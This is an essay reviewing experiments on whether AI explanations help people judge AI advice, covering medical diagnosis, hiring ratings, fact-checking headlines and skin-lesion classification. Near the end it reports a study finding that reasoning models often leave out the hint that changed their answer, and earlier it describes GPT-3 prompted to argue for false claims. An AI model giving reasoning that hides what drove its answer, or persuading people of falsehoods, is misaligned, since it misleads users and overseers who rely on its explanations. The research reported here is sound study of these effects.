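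Early experiments suggested that explanations can make people more likely to accept inaccurate recommendations. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) among those who found this. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, describe another early study, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people who could see how a model worked to be better at correcting its large errors. Instead, these people stayed closer to the model's predictions than people who could not see how it worked.

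### Medical students and AI advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested right and wrong advice separately with 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 real cases, each student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and could then divide the points again. The recommendations were right about 73 percent of the time. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities, and better answers also increased a donation to patients. Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count.

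When the advice was right, students gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 87.4 percent without an explanation and 93.7 percent with one. When the advice was wrong, they gave it 14.3 percent without an explanation and 9.4 percent with one. With these figures, explanations improve the average as long as the AI is right more than about 44 percent of the time. Khanna and colleagues give somewhat smaller effects elsewhere in the paper, including a gain of only 4.3 points in the abstract, but always in the same direction.

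The effects were largest when the student's first diagnosis and the AI's advice disagreed.

| First diagnosis | AI's advice | Before the advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are the average probability students gave to the correct diagnosis. Students who started out right and then received wrong advice lost most of their confidence in the correct answer even without an explanation. Adding an explanation lowered it by another 14 points. For students who started out wrong and received right advice, the explanation raised confidence in the correct answer by almost exactly as much.

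Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate each student must have believed the AI to be. If a student gives a diagnosis probability *p*, and the AI then recommends it, an ideal reasoner would raise the probability to

pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

where μ is the AI's accuracy and its errors fall equally on the other four diagnoses. A student who starts at 40 percent should move to about 88 percent if the AI is right 73 percent of the time. If he moves to 95 percent, he is treating the AI as though it were right 88 percent of the time.

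By this measure, students who saw explanations treated right advice as 88.2 percent accurate and wrong advice as 79.2 percent accurate. Students who saw no explanations already overrated the AI, treating right advice as 83.9 percent accurate and wrong advice as 75.8 percent accurate. Explanations therefore raised the apparent accuracy of right advice by about four points and of wrong advice by about three, so they hardly helped students tell good advice from bad.

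This pattern seems to fit the reassurance view, but the explanations listed symptoms that pointed to the recommended diagnosis, so students may have been weighing medical evidence that happened to mislead them. A group given empty explanations could have shown how much of the effect came from the symptoms, but the experiment didn't include one.

One result suggests that explanations had an effect even before students read the one for a particular case. Before seeing the advice on each case, students predicted how much it would sharpen their beliefs. In cases where the advice turned out to be right, the explanation group expected to learn slightly more (0.815 against 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, they had already read explanations on earlier cases and may have found them useful.

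Explanations still made students' answers worse when the AI was wrong, even if it stated its uncertainty. Some students saw a single diagnosis, while others saw probabilities for several. With probabilities, explanations improved the students' answers by 6.0 points when the AI's advice was right and worsened them by 6.6 when it was wrong. With a single diagnosis, the improvement was 6.6 points and the decline was 3.1. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a coherent story may make people forget that the AI was unsure.

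### Job applicants whom the system underrated

Hunsicker and colleagues gave 218 participants all the information they needed to catch a system's errors. The participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw the system's rating of each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 percent, and gave their own rating. The system's ratings were accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three.

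Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected the rating. When the rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, English skills and final grade lowered the rating of an applicant whose CV, on the same page, showed fluent English and an above-average grade. Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants to notice the contradiction and move further from the system's rating.

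Instead, participants who saw the charts stayed significantly closer to the inaccurate ratings than those who did not, and the charts made no significant difference when the rating was accurate. Participants overall did notice that something was wrong, since they placed their own ratings an average of about 27 points from the inaccurate ratings and 15 points from the accurate ones.

Hunsicker and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and the "accurate" ratings came from only six graduate students, so the result needs to be replicated. They suggest that simply having an explanation may sway people, whatever it contains. However, a chart with most of its bars pointing down also gives people a reason to rate an applicant low, and nobody in the study saw an empty or neutral chart.

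Participants' questionnaire answers only partly fit the idea that explanations provide comfort. Those who saw charts felt they understood the system better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). But they did not trust it more or think it more competent, even though the explanations changed what they did.

### Explanations that argue for falsehoods

If people respond to the content of an explanation, a well-written argument for a false claim should mislead them more than the claim alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 Americans in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Participants rated 20 statements for truth from 1 to 5, saw AI feedback on each, and could then revise their ratings. The published results concern news headlines. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others saw an explanation that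 the language model GPT-3 had written to complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". Some of the feedback was honest, and some was the reverse of the truth.

A wrong label alone made people rate false headlines 0.71 points higher and true headlines 1.72 points lower. Adding an explanation increased both effects by more than 40 percent, raising the ratings of false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering those of true ones by another 0.72.

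Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and it may be a poor measure of how convincing the deceptive texts were. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but lower it by three after a deceptive one. If most first ratings were on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations had more room to change them.

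Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they appeared to support the label but did not. People found these less credible and were less influenced by them, which suggests that people don't simply accept anything in the form of a reason.

Trust does not seem to explain the extra effect of the arguments either. A wrong label had more influence on people who said they trusted the AI, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence more for them than for others. People who trusted the AI may have followed the label because it came from the AI, while the argument persuaded people whether or not they trusted it. The researchers had selected the explanations for their quality, so GPT-3's ordinary output might have been less persuasive. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so they could be more persuasive.

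Even an explanation with no real model behind it can make people more likely to accept a system's answers. Sadeghi and colleagues told 162 people that a system called SAL3 would help them classify items in data sets. SAL3 guessed at random and was wrong half the time, but an algorithm produced a plausible justification for each guess. People who saw the justifications changed their answers to match SAL3's significantly more often than people who saw only its guesses. They were also more confident in their final answers and trusted the system more.

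Following a system that guesses at random brings no benefit on average in tasks with two possible answers, so any comfort these people gained was unfounded. The researchers had chosen tasks in which people could not easily judge whether an answer was correct, and participants could see nothing obviously wrong with the justifications. Most people who read a reason for a loan decision are in the same position.

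### When people can check the answer

Explanations sometimes help people notice errors. In an experiment that Sadeghi and colleagues cite, people rightly trusted an image classifier less after an explanation showed that it had recognised wolves by the snow in the background. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question an AI's decision if its written and visual explanations conflicted, but they could be doubly misled when both were wrong.

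Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) attribute such differences to effort. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people have no easy way to catch a mistake and may accept the AI's answer. They found that explanations reduce this overreliance when they make the answer easier to check. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see within seconds whether the line crosses a wall.

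In a related argument, Fok and Weld say that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A SHAP score of −0.25 for income shows the loan officer what the model used, but not whether the applicant will repay. She can, however, check a reason such as "missed two payments in March" against the account, and may find that the payments arrived. She would then know that reason was wrong, although she still could not be sure that the applicant will repay.

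This suggests that explanations are most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check once someone points out where to look. If people can easily judge the answer themselves, they have little need for an explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues note that in Bansal's experiments, people were up to three times as likely to say they mostly ignored the AI when judging the tone of a text as when answering law school admission test questions. If people can't check the answer even with an explanation, they can only judge whether the explanation sounds plausible, and wrong answers can have plausible explanations too.

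Being able to check an explanation does not ensure that people reject a wrong answer. Hunsicker and colleagues put the chart and the CV it contradicted on the same page, and participants still stayed closer to the wrong rating. They had six CVs to read and finished the whole study in about 13 minutes on average. They may have felt that comparing five bars with a CV was not worth the effort, which fits the effort-based account.

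Researchers have therefore tried to make people do some of the thinking themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes this approach from efforts to explain the AI. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which limiting people's access to the AI's recommendation made them rely on it less when it was wrong, although they found the task more demanding. In another experiment, people spotted logically flawed statements better when an AI turned relevant information into questions than when a system that was always correct gave them explanations. An explanation's information may help people more if they have to use it before they can accept the answer.

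### Laypeople and clinicians

If the benefit of explanations depends on checking them, experts should gain more than laypeople because experts know more about what to check. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

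The 623 laypeople looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone who used it saw its prediction and its confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, images of similar cases, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no AI.

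| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They would therefore lower average accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58 percent of the time. These differences are uncertain because the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and the extra harm from written explanations was only just significant (p = .035).

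Laypeople also made little distinction between good and bad explanations, as rated by three dermatologists for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised accuracy by about 12 points more than poor heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, people who read written explanations were worse at judging whether their own answers were right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. People who used an explanation to check the diagnosis should have preferred a specific one.

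The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, out of hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

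Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that people need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation's content.

But the physicians also had much less accuracy to lose. A wrong prediction can lower someone's accuracy only in cases that they would otherwise have got right. The physicians got about one in nine right, while the laypeople, who chose between two answers, were right 70 percent of the time without help. A physician who abandoned one wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis would seem unaffected, even though she had followed the AI.

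Because the tasks had differed, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were about 7 percentage points more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right (p = .037). This supports the role of expertise, but the measure is imperfect, because a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and gave another wrong one would still count as deferential.

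The physicians' protection may also have depended on making their own diagnosis first. Among physicians who read written explanations, seeing the AI's output before giving any answer raised the share who were deferential by 19 points. This order did not significantly change the final accuracy of physicians or laypeople. A bank that wanted its officers to question the model could ask for their judgement before showing them the label, but an officer who defends her first judgement too strongly would also reject good advice.

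Written explanations did have one clear benefit for the physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. The benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A physician who can tell when she might be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, so this information is useful even if her diagnosis stays the same.

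In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians trusted the AI and their own diagnoses more when the AI's support came with explanations, but the explanations did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Unless their confidence rose mainly in correct diagnoses, the clinicians gained reassurance without information.

### Explanations written by language models

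Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, which makes it harder for people to judge the answer by its explanation. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking whether they are accurate or consistent. It proposes showing supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, to correct unjustified doubt without encouraging people who already follow the AI too readily.

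When people explain things to each other, the explanation can help the listener judge whether the speaker is right. Khanna and colleagues cite research by Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) in which explanations helped accurate information spread, largely because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. Someone who is wrong may hesitate or say less. According to Khanna and colleagues, an AI's explanations are about equally rich whether its advice is right or wrong, so richness doesn't help people tell the two apart. People who have learned to trust detailed human explanations may therefore reasonably trust detailed AI explanations too, even though detail is no longer a sign of accuracy.

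The reasons a language model gives for an answer may also differ from what produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint that had changed it. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

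Some of the written explanations in these experiments could not have been faithful, because the reasons they gave did not lead to the output. Xu and colleagues used one model to diagnose the photographs and then had another, GPT-4V, write reasons for the first model's predictions. Danry and colleagues chose the label first and then had GPT-3 complete the sentence.

People can still learn something about the world from such an explanation. GPT-4V rarely invented features that were not in the photographs. If it mentioned an irregular border, a physician could look at the border and decide whether it suggested cancer, no matter what the first model had relied on. Similarly, in the earlier example, a model lowered an applicant's score because of his postcode, but the explanation gave his employment gap as the reason. If the gap is real and people with such gaps repay less often, the officer has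 learned something that helps her predict repayment.

But she has learned nothing true about the model. She will expect an applicant with the same postcode and no gap to do better, and an auditor who relied on the explanation would not discover that the model uses postcodes.

Even the information an unfaithful explanation gives about the world deserves less weight, because the language model was given an answer and looked for reasons to support it. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the written explanation treated the mole's uneven shape, colour and border as signs of cancer. These descriptions were plausible, but the language model had selected and interpreted the features to fit the diagnosis.

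How much a reader should learn from a supporting reason depends on whether the language model could have found one for a wrong answer. Suppose the AI is right in 10 of 12 cases, as it was for the laypeople. If the language model can write a convincing reason for every diagnosis, reading one leaves the probability that the AI is right at 83 percent. If it can do so for 95 percent of right diagnoses and 60 percent of wrong ones, a convincing reason raises the probability to 89 percent, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 38 percent. The reader then benefits most from unconvincing reasons, which she never sees if the language model always produces convincing ones.
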